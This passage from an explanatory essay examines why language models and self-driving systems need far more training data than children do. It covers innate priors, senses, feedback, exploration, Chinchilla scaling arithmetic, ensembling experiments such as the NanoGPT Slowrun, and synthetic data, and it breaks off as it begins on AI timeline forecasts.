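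Twenty hours is too low a count because it leaves out most of what the teenager knows, but 80,000 hours includes time spent on activities such as reading, which isn't practice at judging distances. On the machine's side, fleets record long stretches of uneventful motorway that developers may never use for training. The companies also want a driver much safer than a 16-year-old with 20 hours of practice, so some of the extra data goes toward a higher level of skill.

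Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's training data without counting the teenager's earlier life. But he argues that no known general-purpose learning algorithm could drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of roaming virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

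This argument is better than the one from mileage because it compares learners with the same experience. Its weak point is assuming that a company would already have built such a system if it could. The model might be too large to run on a car's computer or too expensive to train, though Byrnes rejects both explanations.

His opponent in the exchange accepts that some ideas are missing, especially about how to learn a model of the world that carries over to new tasks, but thinks the size of the computer matters too. He gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Two years around the clock is about 17,500 hours. Even if he is right, the machine would need nearly 900 times as much time on the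 road as Patel's teenager.

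## What children bring that models lack

Children have an evolved brain, several senses and a family that responds to them, while most language models start with only text. In 2023 Frank suggested three explanations for why models need more data than children. Evolution may give infants a head start, the senses may give words something to refer to, and conversation may teach more than text written for strangers. All three could be true. Each implies that a model should need less data once researchers supply what it lacks, and they have begun to test this with small models.

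### Evolution as pretraining

Defenders of machine learning often argue that newborns don't start from scratch. Natural selection has shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps birth corresponds to the end of pretraining, and everything a child hears afterwards to fine-tuning.

Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to hold the results of such pretraining. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives its length as about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so takes 2 bits, which makes the whole genome 800 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a full byte for each.) The 1% to 2% that codes for proteins is 8 to 16 megabytes, and that has to cover the whole body. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the current frontier, takes up 10 terabytes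 at two bytes per parameter, 12,500 times as much as the genome.

Patel concludes that evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the formulas that score a learner's errors and so determine what it learns. The equivalent of training a model's parameters would happen after birth, as experience changes the connections between brain cells.

The size comparison rules out less innate knowledge than it seems to, because part of a frontier model's 10 terabytes stores subjects such as law and chemistry, which nobody thinks newborns know. GPT-BERT, which did well on BabyLM's grammar tests, has a version with only 31 million parameters, which take up 62 megabytes. The genome could hold that much data, though it also has to specify a great deal else.

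A genome can describe a large network without listing every connection. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* treats evolution as an outer loop that improves a short description of a network, and learning as an inner loop that starts from the network produced from that description. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of this method in which a small network generates the parameters of a larger one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated this way did as well on two tasks as directly trained networks, and that their parameters compressed much further.

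Animals clearly inherit some abilities. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea and human fetuses recognizing face-like shapes. So Patel's conclusion is too strong if it means evolution supplied no knowledge. But none of this evidence shows that children inherit much that would reduce the number of words they need to hear.

His other argument doesn't depend on storage. Even if pretraining only brings a model to the level of a newborn, the model should then learn new skills with as little teaching as a person needs. Yet developers need hundreds of experts to teach it one professional skill. This is the better argument, at least for skills that a model can't learn from a prompt.

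One experiment shows that a head start can be useful without containing any facts about the world. Knoche, the LessWrong contributor who recalculated LeCun's estimate of visual data, reports that Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model first on 160 million tokens of patterns that simple random rules had generated on a grid, then on ordinary text. It learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without the first stage. It also beat a model whose first stage was 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The patterns apparently taught the model to work out hidden rules from context. Evolution might supply this kind of ability in compact form, but saving about a third of the training text would close little of the thousandfold gap between models and children.

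Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose a two-level search of this kind, in which an outer loop sets a learner's starting state and an inner loop runs the learner's life. To test how much inherited knowledge matters, researchers could limit the description of the starting state to 10 megabytes, run the search on many languages other than English, and then train the resulting learner on 10 million words of English. They could then repeat the search but let it set only the learning goals, with random starting parameters. Patel's account would look right if the second learner learned as quickly as the first, but if the first needed far fewer words, inherited knowledge would matter more than he allows.

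### Inherited rewards

Engineers usually give a model one simple learning goal, such as predicting the next token. In a 2025 interview with Patel (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*), Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, said he suspects that evolution gave the brain many specific goals. These would apply to different brain areas and switch on at different ages, so that together they work as a curriculum.

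He draws on Byrnes's theory of how such goals could apply to things that evolution never encountered. The theory divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus and contains innate reactions. For example:

1. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them.
2. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing at the time.
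3. The cortex has learned a concept of spiders, which is often active just before a flinch, so the prediction comes to depend on that concept.
4. When someone says "There's a spider on your back", the word activates the concept and the person reacts without seeing anything.

The genome has to specify the flinch and the predictor, but not the word "spider". The same mechanism could link an inborn response to friendly faces with a learned idea of who is worth listening to. Patel points out in the interview that a reward function can take a single line of code, so a thousand of them would easily fit in a small genome.

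Marblestone's evidence comes from surveys of cell types in the mouse brain. The steering regions contain many more unusual types than the cortex does. This makes sense if each innate reaction needs its own wiring, because cells need distinctive proteins to find the right partners without learning. But the same regions also control functions such as hunger, which would need special wiring whether or not it helped with learning. The surveys therefore fit the theory without showing that inherited rewards save data. Marblestone calls the idea a hunch and says several times that nobody knows.

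Of the things children bring to learning, curiosity has the best support from machine learning. Knoche cites Agent57, a game-playing program that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It passed the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary rewards are so rare that many earlier programs failed. This result shows that a built-in reward can make a hard game learnable, but it doesn't show that the program needed as little practice as a person.

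Knoche replies to Marblestone that evolution produced its rewards through a search that ran for hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as one trial. Developers would need some substitute for that search. Curiosity may be easy to rediscover, but rewards tuned to human social life may be harder.

That is a good reason to expect inherited rewards to be hard to copy, but it gives little reason to doubt that they help children, since a long search can have a short answer. A thief may need a million attempts to find a six-digit code, but can then write it on a scrap of paper. A bigger problem for Marblestone is that Byrnes, whose theory he uses, seems to think rewards explain little of the gap. According to Knoche, Byrnes mainly attributes the gap to an undiscovered way of learning a model of the world and planning with it.

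Researchers could use the BabyView recordings to test a social reward. Gemini selected the tenth of the moments from which models learned words best, but researchers could instead reward a model for following the speaker's gaze and see whether it finds those moments itself. If it learned as many words from a tenth of the footage as from all of it, an inherited preference for following gaze would account for a tenfold difference in the data needed.

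### Sight, touch and the evidence from blind people

When an adult points at a striped, horse-like animal and says "zebra", a child who already knows about animals has little to learn except the sound of the word. A model trained on text has to work out what zebras are from the words that appear near "zebra". On this view, children need few words because they have already learned most meanings by looking and touching.

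Byrnes and Patel both answer that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes thinks sight provides more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, and he extends the point to deafblind people. If children's efficiency depended on the quantity of sensory data, losing 99% of it should severely harm general intelligence, and it doesn't. Neither cites studies, but *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2023) cites research showing that adults born blind have a rich understanding of words about seeing.

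Blind children learn language without visual input, which is a strong argument against explaining the gap between children and models by the amount of data each receives. It doesn't show that the senses are unimportant. A blind child can hold a cup, drink from it and hear someone name it, and a deafblind child can do the first two and learn the name through touch. Perhaps any one sense is enough to connect words to the things they refer to. If so, losing sight would do little harm to language learning, but losing everything except text would do a lot.

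The argument also doesn't address the data gap directly, because it concerns the skill people eventually reach rather than how much experience they need to reach it. A blind child who had to hear twice as many words as a sighted child to reach a given vocabulary could still become an equally capable adult. To settle this, researchers would have to record blind and sighted children and compare how many words each had heard by the same level of skill.

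Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than the 200 million tokens he estimates a person receives by adulthood, yet reach full general intelligence. He doesn't count the signs they see, so the size of the difference is unclear. If he is right, human learning looks even more efficient.

Experiments with models have found small benefits from adding pictures to text, mostly for learning word meanings. Zhuang and colleagues trained models on between 64,000 and 32 million words of picture captions. Some models were given only the captions, some were given the captions with their pictures, and some were given each word separately as a label for the picture. The last group could learn only from the pictures, because they were never given words in combination.

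With little data, these label-trained models did better than text-only models at judging which words are related and what properties things have, but worse at grammatical categories and at relations such as opposites. By 50 million tokens, text-only models matched or beat them even on the tests where pictures had helped. Adding pictures to full captions helped little or not at all, so the methods tested were poor at combining them.

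Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, gave a language model visual information only at the start. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, usually random at first. Bylinina replaced many of these lists with averages of an image network's output for pictures of the thing the token names, then trained the model on about 10 million words of text. Across nine combinations of vocabulary and image network, scores on a test of object properties rose by an average of 1.3 points, while grammar scores didn't improve consistently.

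In another test, the model had to prefer "A cucumber is green" to "A dune is green". Models with the visual start scored 2 to 3 points higher than those without, and were already ahead after a million words. However, the words with pictures were also the common ones. When Bylinina compared words of similar frequency, scores rose about equally for pairs with and without pictured nouns, so the test can't show that the models learned about cucumbers from pictures of them.

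Grammar seems to benefit least from pictures. Warstadt and colleagues describe a study by Amariucai and Warstadt (2023) in which adding pictures slightly improved scores on grammar tests with 10 million words of training text, but not with 100 million. These comparisons can mislead because adding captioned pictures usually also changes the training text, as *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) notes about its own experiments.

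A cleaner test would give three models the same transcripts of a child's day. The first would receive only the transcripts, the second would also receive the matching video, and the third would receive video from the wrong moments. Researchers would then count how many words each model needed to reach the same score on a test of word meanings. A fourth model could receive the transcripts with data from a robot's touch sensors instead of video, which would be closer to a blind child's experience than any text-only model.

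### People who answer back

*Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) describes a framework by the psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues, who argue that children learn language quickly because they learn socially and actively, rather than because of how much they hear. Children's growing social, mental and physical skills keep changing what they can learn from. A baby who starts to crawl can reach new toys, and one who starts to point can get adults to name them.

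The institute says that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. This figure appears to compare total input, since GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, which a child would need about 83,000 years to hear at the Denver average. The framework combines evidence from several fields but doesn't quantify how much of the gap each part explains.

Researchers can isolate the effect of each kind of parental response more easily in models than in children, who receive every kind at once. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, trained small models on speech to children. They then trained other networks on real conversations to predict how a parent would respond to an utterance, and used each network's predictions to reward the small models. The table shows how many percentage points each reward added to or subtracted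 from the estimated chance that a model's utterance was grammatical.

| Parent's response | Example | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence pattern | "Mommy eats too", after "I eat" | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Asks for clarification | "What?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledges | "Okay" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Shows warmth | "That's amazing!" | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Stays on the child's topic | – | −9.2 | −6.1 |

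The effect of acknowledgements was too small to distinguish from chance. Staying on topic may have backfired because parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence correctly, so on-topic replies also follow mistakes. Warmth made the models' utterances longer, which gave them more chances to make errors.

None of these rewards reliably improved scores on grammatical sentence pairs, although an artificial reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did. The models may have learned to favour safe sentences without learning new grammar. Sentence pairs also miss many of the errors children make in speech, so Liu and colleagues leave the question open.

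Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) report a much larger saving in *Once Upon a Time*. Their student model wrote stories, and a version of Llama 3.1 rated them. A model that had read 90 million words and then received 1 million words of input in this interactive stage wrote better stories than one that had read 500 million. The interaction therefore improved its stories as much as reading another 410 million words would have.

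The factor of 410 needs several qualifications. The extra reading repeated the same text. The student also wrote 331,200 stories of up to 100 tokens each, which could add about 25 million words to its exposure and reduce the factor to about 16. Llama both trained the student and judged the result. Most other test scores hardly changed, though the model's score for keeping track of things in a story rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. The experiment is good evidence that feedback can teach a particular skill quickly, but weak evidence that feedback explains how children learn language from so few words.

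A teacher might also help a model partly by supplying text, rather than by responding to what the model says. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) found that continuing feedback made a small model's conversation more coherent, while a fixed set of demonstrations did little. To separate the two effects fully, researchers could have a teacher reply to one model and give the same replies to a second model. If the first model reached the same level as the second with far fewer words, the advantage would come from the timing and relevance of the replies.

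### Choosing what to learn

The psychologist Alison Gopnik puts more weight on exploration. On the podcast Mindscape, she describes children as explorers and adults as people who exploit what they think they already know. Her *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) compares children with machines through three stories, one about a digital child.

Even babies who can't yet move around choose what to look at. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) describes a study of 144 babies who watched cartoon animals, most of them repeated. The babies looked longer at new animals than at familiar ones, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of efficient exploration. A learner that turns away from what it already knows wastes less of its experience, whereas an AI model in ordinary pretraining has to process whatever comes next.

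One study cited in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) found that people learn less about causes when someone tells them what to do than when they decide for themselves. Choosing their own actions may help people learn even when the information is the same.

Dupoux and colleagues note that programs that learn by acting, through trial and error, often need huge numbers of attempts at even simple tasks. They think watching and acting have to support each other. Watching gives a learner a compact picture of the world, which narrows down what to try, and acting helps it distinguish causes from coincidences. Their proposed design adds a controller that decides when to watch and when to act, a choice engineers currently make by hand.

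Researchers could use a simulated home to test how much choosing what to look at and pick up helps a model learn. One model could make these choices for 1,000 hours, and a second could train on a recording of everything the first saw and did. A third could train on 1,000 hours of random movement. Comparing the second and third would show how much good choices improve the data, and comparing the first and second would show whether learners benefit from making the choices themselves.

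### Intelligent from the start

The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum thinks the order of learning is the main difference. AI can "start very dumb and become very smart", he said at the MIT event, while people start out intelligent at simple things and build on them. His colleague Jacob Andreas said that language models learn from the writing of intelligent adults and skip what children learn before they can talk.

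An old philosophical argument supports this view. Bylinina contrasts Augustine's account of learning words with Wittgenstein's reply. Augustine remembered learning words from adults who named things and pointed at them. Wittgenstein replied that pointing works only if the learner already divides the scene into objects and properties, because someone who points at a rolling red ball could mean the ball, its colour or its movement. If infants have the inborn notions of objects and agents that Chollet assumed, they start with part of what they need to understand pointing.

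Tenenbaum's best example is a system that a group at MIT built for a competition on infant common sense. It inferred people's likely goals and beliefs from their actions, and succeeded on 98% of a set of tasks based on infant development. This shows that a machine can have an infant's understanding of simple scenes if its designers build in the right assumptions, but not that it would then learn language from fewer words, which is what matters for the data gap. The games in which hand-written concepts brought a program close to human efficiency are better evidence, but they were much simpler than language.

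Early knowledge may be learned rather than inherited. Dupoux and colleagues cite findings that babies can tell monkey faces apart at six months but lose the ability by nine months, as they specialize in human faces. Infants are evidently learning from what they see well before they talk. If most early knowledge comes from such learning, it also takes experience to acquire, and a count that starts with the first word omits that experience.

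A test could train a model on simulated scenes in which objects persist, fall and block one another, and people pursue goals, then give it 10 million words about similar scenes, which is within the amount a child hears. Lee and colleagues found that even meaningless grid patterns speed up later learning, so a second model would first need to train on equally complicated scenes with false physics, where objects vanish or pass through walls. If the first model needed many fewer words than the second to understand what people were talking about, the difference would come from knowing how the world works.

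## Whether larger models and more computation can replace data

The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells, while a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters, according to Patel. Larger models generally need less data to predict text equally well, so perhaps people need little data because their brains have so many connections. If so, developers could narrow the data gap by building larger models, or by spending more computation on the text they already have.

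### What the Chinchilla law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they then built on its advice:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

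- L is the loss, a measure of error. For each token, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take minus its natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all tokens, so lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
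- A and a describe how much a limited number of parameters adds to the loss, and how quickly that falls as the model grows.
- B and b do the same for limited data.

The amount of computation is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model is one that splits a fixed amount of computation between parameters and data so that the loss is as low as possible. Suppose developers start with such a model and then allow it unlimited parameters. The data it needs for the same loss follows in four steps:

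1. Making the model 1% larger and its dataset 1% smaller leaves the computation about the same. It lowers the parameter term by a% and raises the data term by b%. At the optimum these changes cancel, so a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
2. The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to (1 + b/a) times its old value without raising the loss.
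4. If D′ is the new amount of data, B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, which gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' published values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the data requirement falls by a factor of about 8.5. But those values need correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants less accurate. Their version is:

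L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

These constants reduce the factor to about 7.1. The table shows how much less data a compute-optimal model would need if it had more parameters.

| Increase in parameters | Data saving, original constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 times | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 8.5 | 7.1 |

Under this law, making a model 20 times larger, from 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion, would reduce the data it needs to about a quarter.

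Patel rounds the limit to 10 and compares it with his estimate that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models. Since no number of parameters could make up that difference, he concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". In the formula, such a learner would have different constants. For example, to cut the data a thousandfold with everything else unchanged, B would have to fall to about a twelfth of its current value. Developers would need a better way of learning, better data or a better starting point to achieve that, because adding parameters doesn't change B.

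### How far the formula reaches

Patel's arithmetic is correct, but the formula was made for a very different kind of training. Hoffmann and colleagues' smallest dataset had 5 billion tokens, almost 40 times the 100 million words (about 133 million tokens) that BabyLM allows for a childhood. Their models also had far fewer parameters per token than a brain has synapses. Chinchilla had 20 tokens for every parameter, while a brain would get about one token for every 750,000 synapses if it has 100 trillion synapses and hears 100 million words.

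The formula fails well before it reaches the brain's ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because their losses were much higher than the formula predicts. This suggests that ordinary training wastes the capacity of a very large model on a small dataset, so the true saving from adding parameters could be less than sevenfold.

The formula also seems to predict too high a loss for small datasets. For 100 million tokens, the corrected version predicts a loss of at least 4.29, even with unlimited parameters. But *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 3.80 for a model with 1.8 billion parameters after one pass over 100 million tokens of web text. Losses on different text aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make the predicted minimum of little use for datasets this small.

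The factor of 7 also depends on starting with a compute-optimal model. Developers often train smaller models on much more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Adding parameters to such a model can reduce the data it needs by a larger factor. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula gives a maximum reduction by a factor of about 33. Training would still take about 450 billion tokens, thousands of times a child's input.

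Another assumption is that the effects of parameters and data add up. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the benefit of extra parameters depends on the amount of data. On two sets of training runs, the formula's error in predicting the results of larger models was two-thirds to four-fifths lower than the Chinchilla formula's. Patel says different constants wouldn't change his conclusion. That is true of any plausible constants in the same formula, but a different formula could have a different limit.

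*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the Chinchilla law still works well for its original purpose, which is deciding how to divide computation between parameters and data. While there was plenty of new text to train on, people rarely asked the separate question of how little data an enormous model could manage with.

### The case that the brain's size matters

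Knoche argues that brains and language models developed under opposite constraints. AI companies had plenty of text and wanted to save computation, so they trained fairly small models on huge datasets. Animals couldn't get more experience than fits in a lifetime, but they could evolve larger brains, which need more food. The brain therefore has a huge number of connections and learns from little data, a combination that would use computation very inefficiently in training a model.

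Knoche estimates that the brain has 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Claude Mythos. Under the Chinchilla law, a model 15 times larger would need about a quarter as much data. Size can therefore explain little of the gap unless brains use their extra capacity much better than the models to which the law was fitted. Knoche attributes the rest of the gap to factors such as prior knowledge and planning.

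The argument may be stronger for self-driving cars. Tesla's widely installed Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. By Knoche's count, the driver's brain is over 4,000 times larger. If driving follows a similar law, a small model's parameter term sets a minimum error that more miles of driving data can't remove. In that case, Tesla may need billions of miles partly because its model has to fit in a car.

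All these comparisons treat one synapse as equivalent to one parameter, which could understate or overstate the brain's capacity. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) found that imitating a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers, which suggests the brain's capacity is larger than its synapse count implies. But much of what a neuron does may be irrelevant to its function, just as an engineer might use 22 parameters to describe the physics of a transistor that only has to switch on and off.

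Some synapses may also perform the same function as others. An image network can use the same parameters to detect an edge anywhere in a picture, whereas the visual cortex needs separate connections for each part of the view. Knoche thinks correcting for this would make little difference, because the early visual areas contain only a few percent of the brain's synapses.

Byrnes rejects the idea that brains are like language models with 100 trillion parameters, though he accepts that it is coherent and would explain both why brains learn from less data and why AI hasn't caught up with them. He thinks brains learn in a different way. They keep learning throughout life, for example, and the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. If he is right, a brain-sized language model wouldn't learn like a brain.

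In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the writer Gwern hypothesizes that brains have far more connections than they need to fit their data, and that they learn with very large updates. A neural network that large, trained this way, would perform badly for most of its training and memorize little, but might eventually find a solution that works well in new situations. This would explain why people generalize well but have poor memories compared with language models. The hypothesis is untested, since nobody has trained a network of that size in this way.

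### Getting more from the same text

Experiments can test more directly whether computation can replace data. The simplest method is to train on the same text again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a dataset were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but that further passes soon became much less useful. Repetition can therefore replace almost three-quarters of the text with little loss in performance. The 2023 study adapted the scaling law by giving repeated text and excess parameters less and less weight (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026).

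Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. Ordinary methods quickly reached a limit. With too many passes, the models began to memorize their training text and got worse on new text. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

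Much stronger weight decay helped. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, so the model keeps only what the training text repeatedly supports. The best setting for the larger models was over 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models did better again, and their loss followed the formula:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion, the second term is only about 0.035, so even an infinitely large model would hardly do better. This is a serious problem for the brain-size argument, because if the formula holds at such sizes, a single network with 100 trillion parameters, trained on this text in this way, would learn little more than one that fits on an ordinary computer.

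Kim and colleagues found that several models together did better than one large model. They trained the models separately and averaged their predictions, a method known as ensembling. Separately trained models tend to pick up different patterns in the text, so each can compensate for what another missed. An ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, performed as well as the researchers' ordinary method would have with 3.75 times as much data. They estimate that this figure would rise to 5.17 times with unlimited models of unlimited size, but that estimate comes from extrapolating one fitted curve from another.

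Ensembles take a lot of computation to run because every model has to process every prompt. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by having eight 300-million-parameter models write training text for one new model of the same size. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Kim and colleagues also reported a larger reduction in the data needed, by a factor of 17.5, for a model that had already finished pretraining. They trained eight versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of extra mathematical text. The ensemble of all eight averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection. However, the larger run used an earlier team's settings, and better settings alone had raised a single model's score by about 5 points on the smaller dataset. Tuning the larger run in the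 same way might have made the reduction smaller.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The company Q Labs tests this question with a contest, the NanoGPT Slowrun. Participants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss on new text wins. That much text is about 75 million words, or 17 years of listening at the Denver average. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), participants cut the amount of data needed by a factor of ten within a few weeks. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens.

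By June, Mandal and colleagues had increased this to 12.9 times. Their method produces many different models without training each from scratch:

1. A model makes two passes over the text. Its updates start large and become small, so it settles on a good solution, and the program saves a copy.
2. The updates become large again, which pushes the model away from that solution and towards another one.
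3. In later rounds, the model learns from the text and also from the probabilities that the previous copy assigned to each possible next token.
4. After many rounds, the program uses a small amount of separate text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

In the main experiment, two such runs produced 128 copies. Averaging all of them gave a loss of 3.003 after 256 passes in total, a saving of about 12 times. Eight independently trained models that used the same number of passes gave a loss of 3.048, a saving of about 10 times. Increasing the total to 960 passes lowered the loss only to 2.987 and raised the saving only to 12.9 times. On three tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, the saving averaged 16 times.

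Ensembling isn't always the best use of computation. With a total of four training passes over the text, a single model trained for all four reached a loss of 3.37, while an ensemble of four models trained for one pass each reached 3.69. Adding models becomes useful once a single model can't gain much from more passes.

These savings are only in distinct text. Over 960 passes, the models process 96 billion tokens to match what an ordinary model learns from 1.3 billion. Byrnes considers such tricks useful for developers who have run out of text but largely irrelevant to comparisons with people. Even if the brain replays experience at night, a 17-year-old can't have gone over every conversation 960 times. The Slowrun is good evidence that models can learn more from the same text than they do in ordinary training, but it only weakly supports the idea that children learn this way.

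### Making new training data

Developers can use computation to generate new training text from existing text instead of training on the same text repeatedly. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a program finds pairs of documents on similar subjects in the training collection. A model learns to generate one document in each pair from the other, then generates new documents based on the rest of the collection. A second model trains on both the original and new documents. The idea is that ordinary training treats each document separately and so misses what related documents have in common.

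Knoche reports that Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. The method produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much distinct text. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of data, that is equivalent to having about six times as much distinct text. But the program that matched the documents had learned from other text, so some of the benefit may have come from outside the collection.

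A computer can also generate training data without using any text. One example is the grid patterns that apparently taught a language model to work out hidden rules. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) gave each cell in a 12-by-12 grid one of ten values. A small random network, different for each sequence, then updated each cell according to its neighbours. The researchers used a file compression program to identify patterns that were too simple, and discarded them. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, this training reduced perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by up to 6% in the main experiments.

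Stern and colleagues cast doubt on this result in October. They reproduced a 5.4% improvement with the original setup, then changed only the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This improved the model trained without grid patterns by 9%, and training on the patterns first then made no difference. Most of the original benefit may therefore have come from compensating for a poor starting point.

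With 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, adding the patterns still lowered the loss, even with good starting values, but the benefit disappeared by a billion tokens. These experiments added the patterns on top of the usual training. When Stern and colleagues instead kept total computation fixed, extra passes over 100 million tokens of text lowered the loss more than any of the artificial data they tried. Models also got worse at predicting the artificial data as soon as they switched to text, which suggests they lose some of what they learned. If evolution gave children a similar head start, it must be one that survives later learning.

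### Comparing the savings with the gap

The table gives the main results for pretraining from scratch. A saving of 10 means the method did as well as its baseline would with ten times as much data.

| Experiment | Text | Use of computation | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Various amounts | Four passes | Nearly 4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | One large model, strong weight decay | 2.1 |
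| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Five such models | 3.75 |
| Yang and colleagues (2025) | Up to 1 trillion tokens, including repeated or generated text | Generated documents | Roughly 6 |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 billion to 98 billion tokens | Grid patterns first | 1.3 to 1.6, but none in a retest |
| Q Labs | 100 million tokens | Ensemble | 10 |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 960 passes, many models | 12.9 |

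Part of the variation comes from differences in the baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with models that already made the best number of passes over the text, while the Slowrun starts from an ordinary model. The savings also should not be multiplied together, because several of the methods use the same techniques, and improving one setting can remove the benefit of another.

The best result, a 12.9-fold reduction in data, exceeds the sevenfold limit from the Chinchilla law, so that limit doesn't apply to every way of training a neural network. But if an ordinary model needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child, a model with that reduction would still need about 80 to 800 times as many. Patel is therefore right that making current models larger won't be enough, and the other known ways of using more computation also fall far short.

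The comparison is rough because the Slowrun mainly measures how well a model predicts web pages, which children don't need to do. A more relevant experiment would use the Slowrun's best methods to train models on transcripts of speech to children, then test them on vocabulary and grammar. The models might need much less additional data to match a child on grammar than on knowledge of the world, since small models already do fairly well on grammar tests.

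It is also unclear whether these savings would carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted from fitted curves that the saving would stay about the same with more data. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that, in models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, the benefit of repeating or paraphrasing text shrank as models got larger and as more original text became available. Even if a 12.9-fold saving did hold for the largest models, one that now trains on 15 trillion tokens would still need over a trillion, nearly 9,000 times the number in 100 million words.

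## What forecasters infer from the gap

Even with every known method for reducing the data it needs, a model still seems to need far more text than a child. Forecasters have cited this gap both as a sign that a much better way of learning has yet to be discovered and as a reason to expect no human-level AI for decades. Much of their disagreement comes from their other assumptions.

### Thirty years of a brain's computation

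In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, tried to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. One of her six starting points was the lifetime anchor, which assumes that training such a system takes about as much computation as a brain does while growing up. She counted this in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) and a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, explain the calculation:

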